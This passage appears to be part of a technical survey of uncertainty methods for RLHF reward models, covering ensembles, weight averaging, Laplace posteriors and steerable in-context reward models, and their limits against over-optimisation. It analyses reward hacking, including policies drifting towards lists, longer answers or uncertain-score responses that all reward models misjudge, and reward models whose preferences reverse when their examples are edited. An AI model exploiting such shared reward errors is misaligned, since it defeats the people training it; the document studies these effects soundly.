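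Suppose twenty responses have a true quality of 1 and scores with a standard error of 0.5, and twenty others have a true quality of 0 and scores with a standard error of 2. The highest score averages about 1.9 in the first group and 3.7 in the second, so best-of-40 usually selects a response of quality 0. Subtracting two standard errors from each score lowers these averages to about 0.9 and −0.3, so best-of-40 then usually selects a response of quality 1. If all forty scores had the same standard error, the subtraction would lower them equally and leave the choice unchanged.

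The amount to subtract grows with the number of candidates. With forty candidates, the most overrated one's score is typically about two standard errors too high, and with 200,000 it is about four and a half too high. Candidates with no realistic chance of winning don't count towards the number, and neither do near-duplicates, because a thousand paraphrases of one answer share most of their error.

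Continuous options are an extreme case of near-duplicates. A policy's parameters can take infinitely many values, but the correction need not be infinite, because neighbouring settings give similar responses with similar errors and so are not separate draws. As a toy case, let the setting be an angle x with error a·cos x + b·sin x, where a and b are independent standard normal numbers that together determine the error at every angle. At each angle, the error has a standard deviation of 1. The largest error over all angles is √(a² + b²), which averages 1.25, about the same as the average largest of six independent standard normal errors.

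An ideal Bayesian would not need to subtract the spread, because a good prior already shrinks unreliable scores. With a standard normal prior on quality, the leading scores of 3.7 and 1.9 in the example shrink to about 0.7 and 1.5, and the response with the more reliable score again ranks first. Subtracting the spread roughly approximates this Bayesian calculation, which nobody can do exactly with a large network.

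Accounting for uncertainty in reward scores can help a lot when the uncertainties are right. Banerjee and colleagues simulated three responses, the worst of which had the least reliable score. A policy that ignored the uncertainties had a 39 per cent chance of ending up worse than its uniform starting policy, compared with 0.15 per cent for one that took them into account. But the simulation drew the errors independently and supplied the true variances, which an ensemble has to estimate from its members' disagreement.

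### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in language models. Instead of human annotators, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they then flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five members, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each, trained for five epochs on identical data with different seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

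With best-of-N and the 44-million-parameter models, all three rules improved the final true score over the average single member, by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and by up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance rule showed no over-optimisation in searches of up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but the mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

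In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited the policy's performance.

This design suits ensembles well. The wrong labels were random flips, and five epochs of training gave each member time to memorise them differently. The experiment also treated the labelling model's preferences as the truth. If that model favoured long answers, long answers counted as better, so the experiment could not include a bias that every annotator shared.

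Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable verdict. They pretrained the T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, with best-of-N and the largest models, they measured how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy:

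| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean score | 90.0% |

Pretraining each member separately more than doubled the gain, but it is also far more expensive, and few developers could afford to pretrain a modern language model five times to get one reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered much less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons scored these results, so it may have shared some of the members' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more over-optimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

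Some failures appeared in every member of the ensemble, so no rule based on disagreement could have caught them. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy instead learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leave less to get wrong.

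### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models of 70 billion parameters take five times the memory and computing time of one. The members of a LoRA ensemble share one frozen network and store only their own small matrices. At rank 16, with one adapted matrix in each of 80 layers, five members add about 105 million parameters instead of another 280 billion. A LoRA ensemble saves memory more than time, because each adapter changes the network's internal states and so needs its own pass over the text.

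Several scalar heads on one shared network need only a single pass, but they can differ only slightly. If the network is frozen and the loss includes a squared penalty, the best head is unique, and every seed converges on it. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective than multiple heads on a shared network against exploitation of reward-model errors.

LoRA members still have all their pretraining in common. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured what that costs in diversity, using small language models that predict text byte by byte. They trained copies together up to a point b in a run of length T, and then let them continue on the same data in different orders. Compared with fully independent runs, the copies lost a share of their disagreement equal to about

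0.857 (b/T)^0.445.

Copies that separate halfway through training lose 63 per cent of their disagreement, and copies that separate with a tenth of the run left lose 82 per cent. LoRA cut the disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with training all the weights. Reward-model training is very short compared with the pretraining before it, so members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed should be among those that lose the most disagreement. The comparison is loose, since a reward model also switches to a new task with a new head, but it fits the small gain from fine-tuning seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

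### Averaging weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single network, which takes no more storage or compute to run than one reward model.

In general, averaging weights should not work. The two-weight network from earlier computes 6x with weights 2 and 3, and also with −2 and −3. Averaging the two outputs gives 6x, but averaging the weights gives 0 and 0, so the resulting network always outputs zero. Weight averaging succeeds only if the members encode what they have learned in compatible ways, and shared pretraining keeps them close enough for that. Ramé and colleagues therefore need shared pretraining, even though it limits the ensemble's diversity. They add what variety they can by changing the learning rate, the dropout (random switching-off of units during training), the order of the data and the checkpoint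 from which each member starts.

Averaging weights can also weaken features that few members learn more than averaging scores does. In a simplified model, a feature affects the score only if the network extracts it and the head uses it. Suppose one of two members has learned a feature, so its extraction and head weights are both 1, and the other member's are both 0. Averaging their scores gives the feature a strength of ½. Averaging their weights makes the extraction and head weights ½ each, so the strength is ¼. If a proportion p of the members learn a feature, its strength is p after averaging scores and p² after averaging weights.

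Weight averaging suppresses whatever is peculiar to one run, including the accidents of wording that let a network memorise a wrong label. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25 per cent of the training labels, the averaged network reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the score ensemble did and was slightly more accurate on responses from unfamiliar policies. A policy trained against an average of six models beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4 per cent of comparisons, as judged by the language model that had labelled the training data. To save computing resources, the reinforcement-learning tests used a score ensemble of only two members, so they don't show how weight averaging compares with the usual ensemble of five. Averaging more members delayed over-optimisation, but the true score still fell eventually.

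Squaring p can also do harm. If every run learns to use length but only half learn to recognise a subtle error, averaging their scores makes length count twice as much as the error, and averaging their weights makes it count four times as much. Ramé and colleagues accept that their method would probably reproduce a reliance on length shared by all the members. Weight averaging also gives no measure of disagreement, because it leaves only one network.

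### How many members does an ensemble really have?

Write e_j for the error of member j, and suppose that every member's error has variance s² and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(mean error) = (1/J²) [J s² + J(J − 1) ρ s²] = s² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With independent errors this would be s²/J. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective size, which is the number of independent members that would do as well:

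effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

As J grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Measurements of ρ have appeared this year for language models acting as judges, which choose between two responses instead of scoring each one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 in a bank of ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. Two fine-tuned judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. For three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the average was 0.56. The formula turns these correlations into effective sizes:

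| Members | ρ = 0.21 | ρ = 0.37 | ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

If a reward model's errors are as correlated across seeds as a judge's, an ensemble of five members is equivalent to about two independent ones, and no ensemble, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.7. Five members would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 30 per cent compared with one, and an unlimited number by 39 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from the first few seeds.

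The high figure for frontier judges is harder to interpret. These judges were right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, so a few wrong reference labels could account for much of it. If 4 per cent of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made real mistakes on 4 per cent of pairs, their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random label noise barely changed the correlation in their open-model bank, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels had little effect.

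A larger effective size does not guarantee better decisions either. Six frontier judges and five open ones together were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier judges from different companies. Yet the majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the group of three.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

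Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the members' scores can detect an error common to all of them. They write the score that member j gives a response as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the true quality, b_j is the member's constant for the prompt and e_j is its error on this response. Now pick any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidates. Replace q with q + h, and every e_j with e_j − h. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does every statistic that anyone could compute from the scores. In the second description, however, the responses have different true qualities and the members share a different error.

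Adding ensemble members trained on the same comparisons does not resolve the ambiguity between valuing length and overrating it, even if all the members agree.

The same framework gives the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores across members. When the members have the same constant for the prompt, it is

E[disagreement] = s² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Adding this to the variance of the mean error gives exactly s², so the total error variance splits into a part that remains after averaging and a part that shows up as disagreement between members. With five members and ρ = 0.37, each part is about half the total. If ρ rises while s stays fixed, the members disagree less and the ensemble's score becomes less reliable.

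Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage that best-of-K selection can do. They assume that the tails of the errors are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, where v describes the ensemble's mean error. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the K candidates, and the expected value of that largest error is at most √(2v ln K). Apart from the constant for the prompt, the winner's score therefore overstates its quality by no more than this on average. The loss from choosing the wrong candidate has a similar limit. For a worse response to win, its error must exceed the best response's error by at least the difference in quality, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of the K errors is at most twice the previous bound. So

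expected loss of quality ≤ 2 √(2v ln K).

For s = 1, ρ = 0.37 and five members, the bound on overstatement is 1.66 with 16 candidates and 2.62 with a thousand. With unlimited members, the bound for a thousand candidates would still be 2.26. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, K, which is consistent with the look-elsewhere argument. Doubling it requires raising K to the fourth power, for example from 16 to 65,536.

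The result holds for a fixed set of draws. It also holds for searches that adapt to earlier scores, if the errors stay within the same limits given everything found so far. Reinforcement learning can violate that condition because it moves the policy towards responses that the ensemble members misjudge, as happened when lists spread through the helpfulness answers.

### Audits of real models

Afrin and Shihab tested their theory on learned judges from several model families. In one audit, four judges had an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56. The true effective size may be somewhat larger because the audit measured each judge's error against another learned judge. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

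A second audit avoided this by using school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Five judges scored up to 32 attempts at each problem by a language model with 360 million parameters, and only 3 per cent of its attempts were correct. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0 per cent of the 120 test problems, while a perfect selector would have reached 36.7 per cent. The best single judge reached 7.5 per cent. Using the minimum score, an uncertainty penalty or a weighting based on the judges' correlations gave 10.8 per cent in each case, too small a difference from the mean to count as an improvement. Averaged over the choice of judges, five did better than one by only 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Using five judges also clearly reduced how much the winner's score was overstated.

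Finally, Afrin and Shihab tried to turn the bound into a certificate for a real ensemble. The certificate requires an upper limit on v, which they estimated by comparing the ensemble's scores with two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. With 80 pairs of responses, the typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the certificate gave no guarantee. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs. A developer with that many trustworthy measurements could also use them to train the reward model.

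Disagreement within an ensemble might instead help to decide which new comparisons to collect, such as ones where the shorter answer is correct. According to Afrin and Shihab, the closest earlier study, by Gleave and Irving, found that choosing comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

### Larger models disagree less

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement changes with size in pairs of open language models, some of which differed only in their seed. They define disagreement as the reduction in prediction loss from pooling the models. It does not reveal the error that remains after pooling, which is the pooled loss above the unavoidable minimum. In the public model families, disagreement fell by roughly 24 to 37 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the remaining error fell faster, by about 42 to 53 per cent. Disagreement therefore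 made up a growing share of the total error as the models grew, although the size of that trend depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss.

No one appears to have repeated this for reward models. For them, the unseen part would include any bias in the labels, and there is no reason to expect a larger network to remove that bias. If disagreement shrinks in the same way, a λ tuned on small ensemble members would subtract too little from the scores of large ones.

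### Does an ensemble penalise complexity?

Averaging the scores of several reward models adds no complexity penalty. Each member minimises the same loss as before and can still fit the labels by accident just as easily. The average is smoother than its members because some of their accidental errors cancel. Subtracting the members' disagreement from the score penalises responses rather than models, by lowering the score of text on which the members' flexibility led to different scores. This detects some of the effects of excess flexibility but does not reduce the flexibility itself. Weight averaging is closer to a regulariser, because it produces one network in which features that few runs learned have less influence.

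Penalties on the members can even make the detector worse. The three earlier reward models fitted the same data using correctness, length or both, so an ensemble of them would disagree sharply about a long, wrong answer. But if each member has the same squared penalty on its two weights, every seed produces the same mixture of the two cues. The members then agree, even though the comparisons still don't show which cue is right.

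Developers could instead reward ensemble members for disagreeing. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with language models, disagreement rose at every size, but the individual members became worse, which cancelled most of the benefit. The extra disagreement came mainly from new mistakes.

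## How can a prior and a posterior be put on so many parameters?

An ensemble consists of a few reward models that fit the comparisons, while a Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over all settings of the parameters. Each response's score therefore has a mean and a standard deviation under the posterior. Training with a squared penalty finds only the most probable setting.

A normal distribution over 8 billion parameters needs a covariance matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries to record how they vary together, which is too large to store. Practical methods therefore put the distribution on something smaller, such as the scalar head, a LoRA adapter, about a thousand factors, or the preference probability itself.

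### Two small-scale ancestors

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. In the version that Chu and Ghahramani developed for preferences in 2005, the scores of any set of items have a joint normal distribution before anyone compares them. A formula for similarity, the kernel, sets the correlation between each two scores. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give the rule that connects scores with choices:

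P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)).

Here f is the score, σ is the size of the annotators' noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whose shape is close to that of the logistic function.

Suppose every response's score has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores of responses A and B are uncorrelated. Response C is similar to A, so its score has a correlation of 0.8 with A's, but it is uncorrelated with B's. If comparisons of A with B raise the expected gap between their scores to 1, A's expected score rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5. C's rises to 0.4, although nobody has judged C. A response whose score is uncorrelated with both A's and B's keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. However many times annotators compare A with B, the variance of A's score cannot fall below 0.5, because the comparisons depend only on the difference between the two scores and cannot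 detect a constant added to both.

Even here the posterior has no exact formula, and the computation needed to approximate it grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. Cercola and colleagues tried to minimise a standard test function using only pairwise comparisons. Their Gaussian process processed about 850 comparisons in ten hours in two dimensions, but ran out of memory after 650 in ten dimensions. The memory failure was probably due to the implementation, since a covariance matrix for 1,300 points takes only about 14 megabytes. But for the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, a matrix with one row per comparison would take more than 5 petabytes.

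A Gaussian process over text also needs a sensible kernel. One option is to use zᵀz′/λ as the covariance of two responses' scores, where z and z′ are the features a language model computes for the responses. The Gaussian process is then equivalent to a linear scalar head whose weights have a normal prior with variance 1/λ. The size of the matrix depends on the number of features rather than the number of comparisons.

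Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, infers a reward from behaviour. It assumes that an agent takes an action more often when it leads to more reward. Suppose one candidate reward makes action a worth 1 more than action b, another makes it worth 1 less, and both start equally probable. Under a logistic choice rule, each observed choice of a multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by e. After three such choices, the first candidate's probability is 95 per cent.

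Calculating how well an action would turn out under a candidate reward requires solving the planning problem for that candidate. A computer can do this thousands of times when there are only a few dozen states, but with a language model, each candidate would need its own reinforcement learning run. Preference data remove this step, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a choice directly from the scores. But they do not reduce the number of candidates. A grid with eleven values per weight has 1,331 points for three weights and about 7 × 10²⁰ for twenty.

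### A posterior for the scalar head

The Laplace approximation avoids the search by fitting a normal distribution around the most probable parameter values. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, gives the calculation for a linear head with score r = θᵀz. The language model that computes the features z stays frozen, and the prior on θ is normal with mean zero and variance 1/λ in every direction.

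Training first finds the most probable weights by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared penalty. The next step is to compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the penalised loss rises in each direction:

H = Σᵢ wᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ + λI, where wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the annotators' choice. A comparison that the model finds evenly balanced has a weight of 0.25, and one with a gap of 2 has a weight of about 0.10. The posterior is then approximately normal, with covariance H⁻¹, and the standard deviation of a score is

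√(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The earlier toy example, with ten unanimous comparisons and λ = 1, shows how close this approximation comes. The most probable gap was 1.63, where w is 0.137, so H = 10 × 0.137 + 1 = 2.37 and the approximate standard deviation is 0.65. Integrating the true posterior numerically gives a mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation of 0.66. The true posterior is skewed slightly to the right because large gaps fit the data almost equally well.

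Cercola and colleagues use the Hessian of only the last layer because the full Hessian is too large to store, computing it requires a pass over a dataset that keeps growing, and it may have negative curvature in some directions, in which case its inverse is not a valid covariance. Their head has about 512 weights, so its Hessian has only about 260,000 entries. It also can't have negative curvature, because every term in the sum is a square and λ is positive.

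### Where the uncertainty comes from the prior alone

In the earlier example, the correct answer is always 100 words longer and annotators choose it 88 per cent of the time. With correctness and length (in hundreds of words) as the two features, every difference z⁺ − z⁻ equals (1, 1), so the data constrain only the sum of the two weights. The differences have no component along (1, −1), the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. The Hessian's curvature in that direction is λ, so the posterior variance there is 1/λ, the same as in the prior.

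With λ = 1, both weights are about 1. The table gives the estimated gap between the correct and the wrong answer, plus or minus one standard deviation, for a familiar pair and for a new pair in which the wrong answer is 300 words longer.

| Data | λ | Familiar pair | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons | 1 | 2.0 ± 0.10 | −2.0 ± 2.83 |
| 1,000,000 comparisons | 1 | 2.0 ± 0.003 | −2.0 ± 2.83 |
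| 1,000,000 comparisons | 100 | 2.0 ± 0.003 | −2.0 ± 0.28 |
| 1,000 comparisons, plus ten in which the correct answer is 100 words shorter and wins | 1 | 2.0 ± 0.10 | 2.3 ± 1.7 |

A penalised model, or an ensemble of them, would give the same estimate of −2 with no indication that the data do not determine the value. In the first row, the posterior gives a range that easily includes zero, and a thousand times as much data of the same kind does not narrow it.

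But a developer who sets λ to 100 gets a confident wrong answer from the same million comparisons, and the fit to familiar pairs gives no reason to prefer one λ to the other. Adding ten well-chosen comparisons reverses the estimate. A Laplace posterior is therefore a good way to choose which comparisons to collect, but it doesn't reliably show how far to trust a score in an untested direction.

The formula for a single score can also include uncertainty that has no effect on comparisons. Suppose a third feature equals 5 for every answer to a medical question. It cancels in every comparison of two such answers, so its weight keeps its prior variance of 1 and adds 25 to the variance of each answer's score. If the other features give two answers standard deviations of 0.1 and 2.83, the extra variance raises these to 5.0 and 5.7. A rule that subtracts the standard deviation from each score would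 then hardly distinguish the reliable answer from the unreliable one. Computing the uncertainty of the gap between the scores, with z − z′ in place of z, removes the shared part.

### From the head to LoRA weights

A posterior on the head treats the features as known. Suppose the language model represents a subtle error and a harmless quirk of wording with the same feature. Then no setting of the head can separate them, and the posterior doesn't include any uncertainty about which one the annotators disliked.

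In 2024, Adam Yang and colleagues (not the team behind GRM) extended the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights of a reward model. The usual method treats the score as linear in the weights near their most probable values. The same formulas then apply, with z replaced by the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights. A direction in weight space keeps its prior variance if, within every pair, moving along it changes both responses' scores by the same amount.

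The Hessian is again the difficulty, because storing it in full for the 21 million adapter parameters in the earlier example would take about 1.8 petabytes. A common shortcut treats the layers as independent, so the posterior ignores any trade-off between them. It also writes each layer's part of the Hessian as a Kronecker product of two smaller square matrices. For an adapter matrix of 16 by 8,192, these have 16 and 8,192 rows, or about 67 million entries in total.

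LoRA's redundant directions can also cause errors in a normal approximation. In the two-weight network that computes 6x, the settings with ab = 6 lie along a curve, but a normal distribution spreads along a straight line. If the approximation is centred where both weights are √6 and has a variance of 10 along that line, random draws from it have an average product of 1 instead of 6. Sampling weights and running the network with them produces this error, but treating the score as linear in the weights avoids it, because the score's slope along the redundant direction is zero.

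### Sparse, non-negative factors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* replaces the ordinary head with a sum over 1,024 factors:

r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ Φₖ, with every θₖ and Φₖ at least zero.

The number θₖ measures how strongly factor k is present in this response, and Φₖ measures how much the factor counts in every response. Both have gamma priors. In the published algorithm, these priors have the density e^(−x), which is highest at zero. The network outputs a distribution for each θₖ instead of a single value. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus η times the KL divergence of these distributions from their priors.

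The prior favours scores built from few factors because it penalises each pair of values by their sum, θ + Φ. If one factor supplies a score of 2, with both values at √2, the penalty is 2.83. If two factors supply 1 each, with all four values at 1, the penalty is 4. A sparsity penalty also favours few factors, and both can leave out correctness if the network represents length more strongly.

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) does well on held-out comparisons. These figures are for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 40,000 training pairs:

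| Test | Plain Bradley-Terry | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 68.8% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench average | 64.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

BNRM's lead over InfoRM is much smaller than its lead over plain Bradley-Terry. With Gemma 2 and 400,000 pairs, InfoRM does better on RewardBench, averaging 80.7 to BNRM's 79.5. But BNRM adds little training time, taking 11.86 hours instead of 11.70 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

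The evidence on length is mixed. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 percentage points, to about 36 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. A correlation across many prompts can fall a long way while the reward model still gives the higher score to the more elaborate of two answers to the same prompt.

It's also doubtful how much of the gains come from Bayesian inference. A standard variational calculation would give the divergence for each response's θ a weight of 1, but the experiments used η = 0.00001. The prior therefore has almost no effect on the θ distributions, and their spread is not a posterior in the usual sense. (For Φ, which all the comparisons share, the right weight with 40,000 pairs would be 0.000025, so η is about right.) When the team cut η by another factor of ten, the RewardBench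 average was 72.7, no lower than before. Most of the gains may come from the non-negative architecture.

The factors are easier to inspect than an ordinary head. The team had GPT-5 describe the most heavily weighted ones, and the descriptions include polite refusals and one-line answers to coding questions. The paper argues that sparsity makes the factors unique up to their order and scale, and that seven families of them recur across seeds, models and datasets. In its table, however, the family for concise mathematical answers is missing from one repeat run and from the run with a different model.

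The team also used an 8-billion-parameter BNRM to train two policies. The paper reports average gains over eight benchmarks of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the eight scores it lists give average gains of only about 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the larger gain comes from one trivia benchmark, on which the policy rose from 33 to 72 per cent. Preference training can't have taught it that many facts, so the rise more likely comes from a change in how it formats answers. Two human experts each judged 50 pairs of responses and on average preferred the trained policy 51 per cent of the time and the model it started from 31 per cent. A comparison with a policy trained against an ordinary reward model would have been more informative, because training on almost any usable reward should beat no training.

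### A distribution over each preference

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the distribution on the probability that one response beats another. Their variational in-context reward model (ICRM) reads N example comparisons before it scores a response, so a developer can change its standard without retraining it. It outputs two numbers per response, a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair, these define a beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, with mean μ and concentration τ:

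μ = σ(u⁺ − u⁻), τ = 1 + ln(1 + e^(s⁺)) + ln(1 + e^(s⁻)).

The mean is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. The concentration τ works like a count of observations, so a larger τ means a narrower distribution. The training loss is the expected loss on the label plus λ/N times the KL divergence from a uniform prior.

Hong and colleagues prove that their loss, unlike the plain Bradley-Terry loss, has a single best setting. For a uniform prior, it is

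μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ), τ* = 2 + N/λ.

The best gap is therefore ln(1 + N/λ). With N = 1 and λ = 1, it is 0.69 and the probability is two thirds, which is the textbook result of updating a uniform prior on one observation. At λ = 0.1, the value they chose for most of their tests, the best gap is 2.40 with one example and 5.08 with sixteen. With sixteen examples, the probability is 99.4 per cent, and the objective treats a single label like 160 unanimous ones.

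Label smoothing with ε = 1/(2 + N/λ) gives exactly the same mean, even when annotators disagree. It is a much simpler method and offers the same guarantee against unlimited gaps. Hong and colleagues go too far when they also describe this guarantee as preventing over-optimisation. The proof treats μ and τ as free numbers for one pair and does not cover the weights of a network. It bounds the gap between two responses that annotators compared, but a policy searches among responses that they did not compare. τ* depends only on N and λ, so it does not measure how much the data reveal about a particular pair. At the optimum, a pair on which annotators split evenly has the same concentration as one on which they all agree.

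The model does follow its examples. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 with 64. A conventional reward model that saw no examples reached 70.2, so the gain mostly makes up for accuracy that the design itself loses. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, the model learned to prefer such responses, with up to 89 per cent accuracy. Anyone who can edit the examples can therefore reverse which responses the model rewards.

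The penalty towards the prior seems to make the steering proportionate. Hong and colleagues reversed a varying share of the examples and measured the gap between that share and the share of choices that reversed. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same format, 0.25 for ICRM without the penalty and 0.10 with it.

They also used ICRM as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The policy solved 53.8 per cent of the 500 problems in MATH500, compared with 51.4 per cent for a policy trained on a conventional reward model and 50.4 per cent for one trained on an exact check of the answers. Each figure has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. With the stronger penalty, λ = 0.5, the ICRM policy solved 50.2 per cent, so this test provides no evidence that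 more regularisation helped the policy.

### Comparing the methods directly

Most papers on uncertain reward models test one method against a plain baseline. *RewardUQ* trains four methods under one procedure.

| Method | Source of the spread in scores | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 two-layer networks on frozen features | 32 billion |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion |
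| Dropout | 20 random maskings of the last features | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace posterior on the weights | 32 billion |

Ensemble members agree too much when the penalty pulls every head towards zero. The small-head method addresses this by pulling each head towards its own random starting weights. Where the comparisons provide no information, each head keeps its starting value, so the members still disagree there.

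The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and scores a response by how much its probability has changed. The spread of these scores under dropout is harder to interpret as a posterior. For a linear head that drops each feature with probability q, the variance of a score is q/(1 − q) times Σ θₖ²zₖ². This variance depends on the weights and on q, so once the weights have settled it doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate.

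All four started from either Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion parameters or more, or the Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on them, which go up to 8 billion. The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 pairs, a Skywork set with 77,000 and the Tulu 3 mixture with 273,000. On the test set, RewardBench, each model gave an interval for every score, and a prediction counted as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap.

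No method was best overall. The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the small heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen features did much better starting from a Skywork reward model than from plain Qwen3, where the LoRA ensemble and dropout outperformed them. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Most methods were reasonably calibrated, with predicted probabilities typically less than 10 percentage points from the observed frequencies, but the bounds from the small heads became much less reliable at 32 billion parameters.

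The result on starting models partly reflects how much data each one had seen. Skywork-Reward-V2 had already learned from 26 million pairs, about 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. A Bayesian head on top of it computes its uncertainty from UltraFeedback's 62,000 pairs alone and treats the features learned earlier as certain. It still makes sense for developers to start from a good reward model before worrying about the method.

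The ranking itself deserves some caution. It uses the score

CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where a is accuracy and CT and CF are the shares of all predictions that are confident and right, and confident and wrong. Take a model with 80 per cent accuracy that is confident on half of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. Its score is 0.37. If the same model reported no uncertainty at all, every prediction would count as confident and the score would rise to 0.40. The paper acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs, and it set separate limits on calibration error when choosing each method's settings, which partly guards against this.

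The Bayesian head is also a rougher approximation than the formula suggests. The experiments leave out the weights wᵢ to save computation, and so count every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In the example of correctness and length, that would shrink the standard deviation on familiar pairs from 0.10 to 0.03. The printed formulas also average the loss when finding the head's best weights but sum it in the Hessian. With 62,000 pairs and λ = 0.01, the prior is then 62,000 times as tight in the first step as in the second. If the code does the same, the uncertainty in untested directions is about 250 times what the prior used in training would imply.

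*RewardUQ* deliberately did not use any of its models as a reward for a policy, to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the details of reinforcement learning. But RewardBench's responses are fixed in advance, whereas a policy trained to maximise the score minus its uncertainty will drift towards responses whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as it drifts towards those whose score is too high.

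## Can Bayesian model comparison choose between reward models?

A posterior shows which parameter settings are plausible within one reward model. Developers also have to choose between models, such as two sizes of network, two LoRA ranks, or λ = 1 and λ = 100. Bayesian model comparison makes this choice using the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence, which is the probability that a model gives the data after averaging over its prior:

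p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ.

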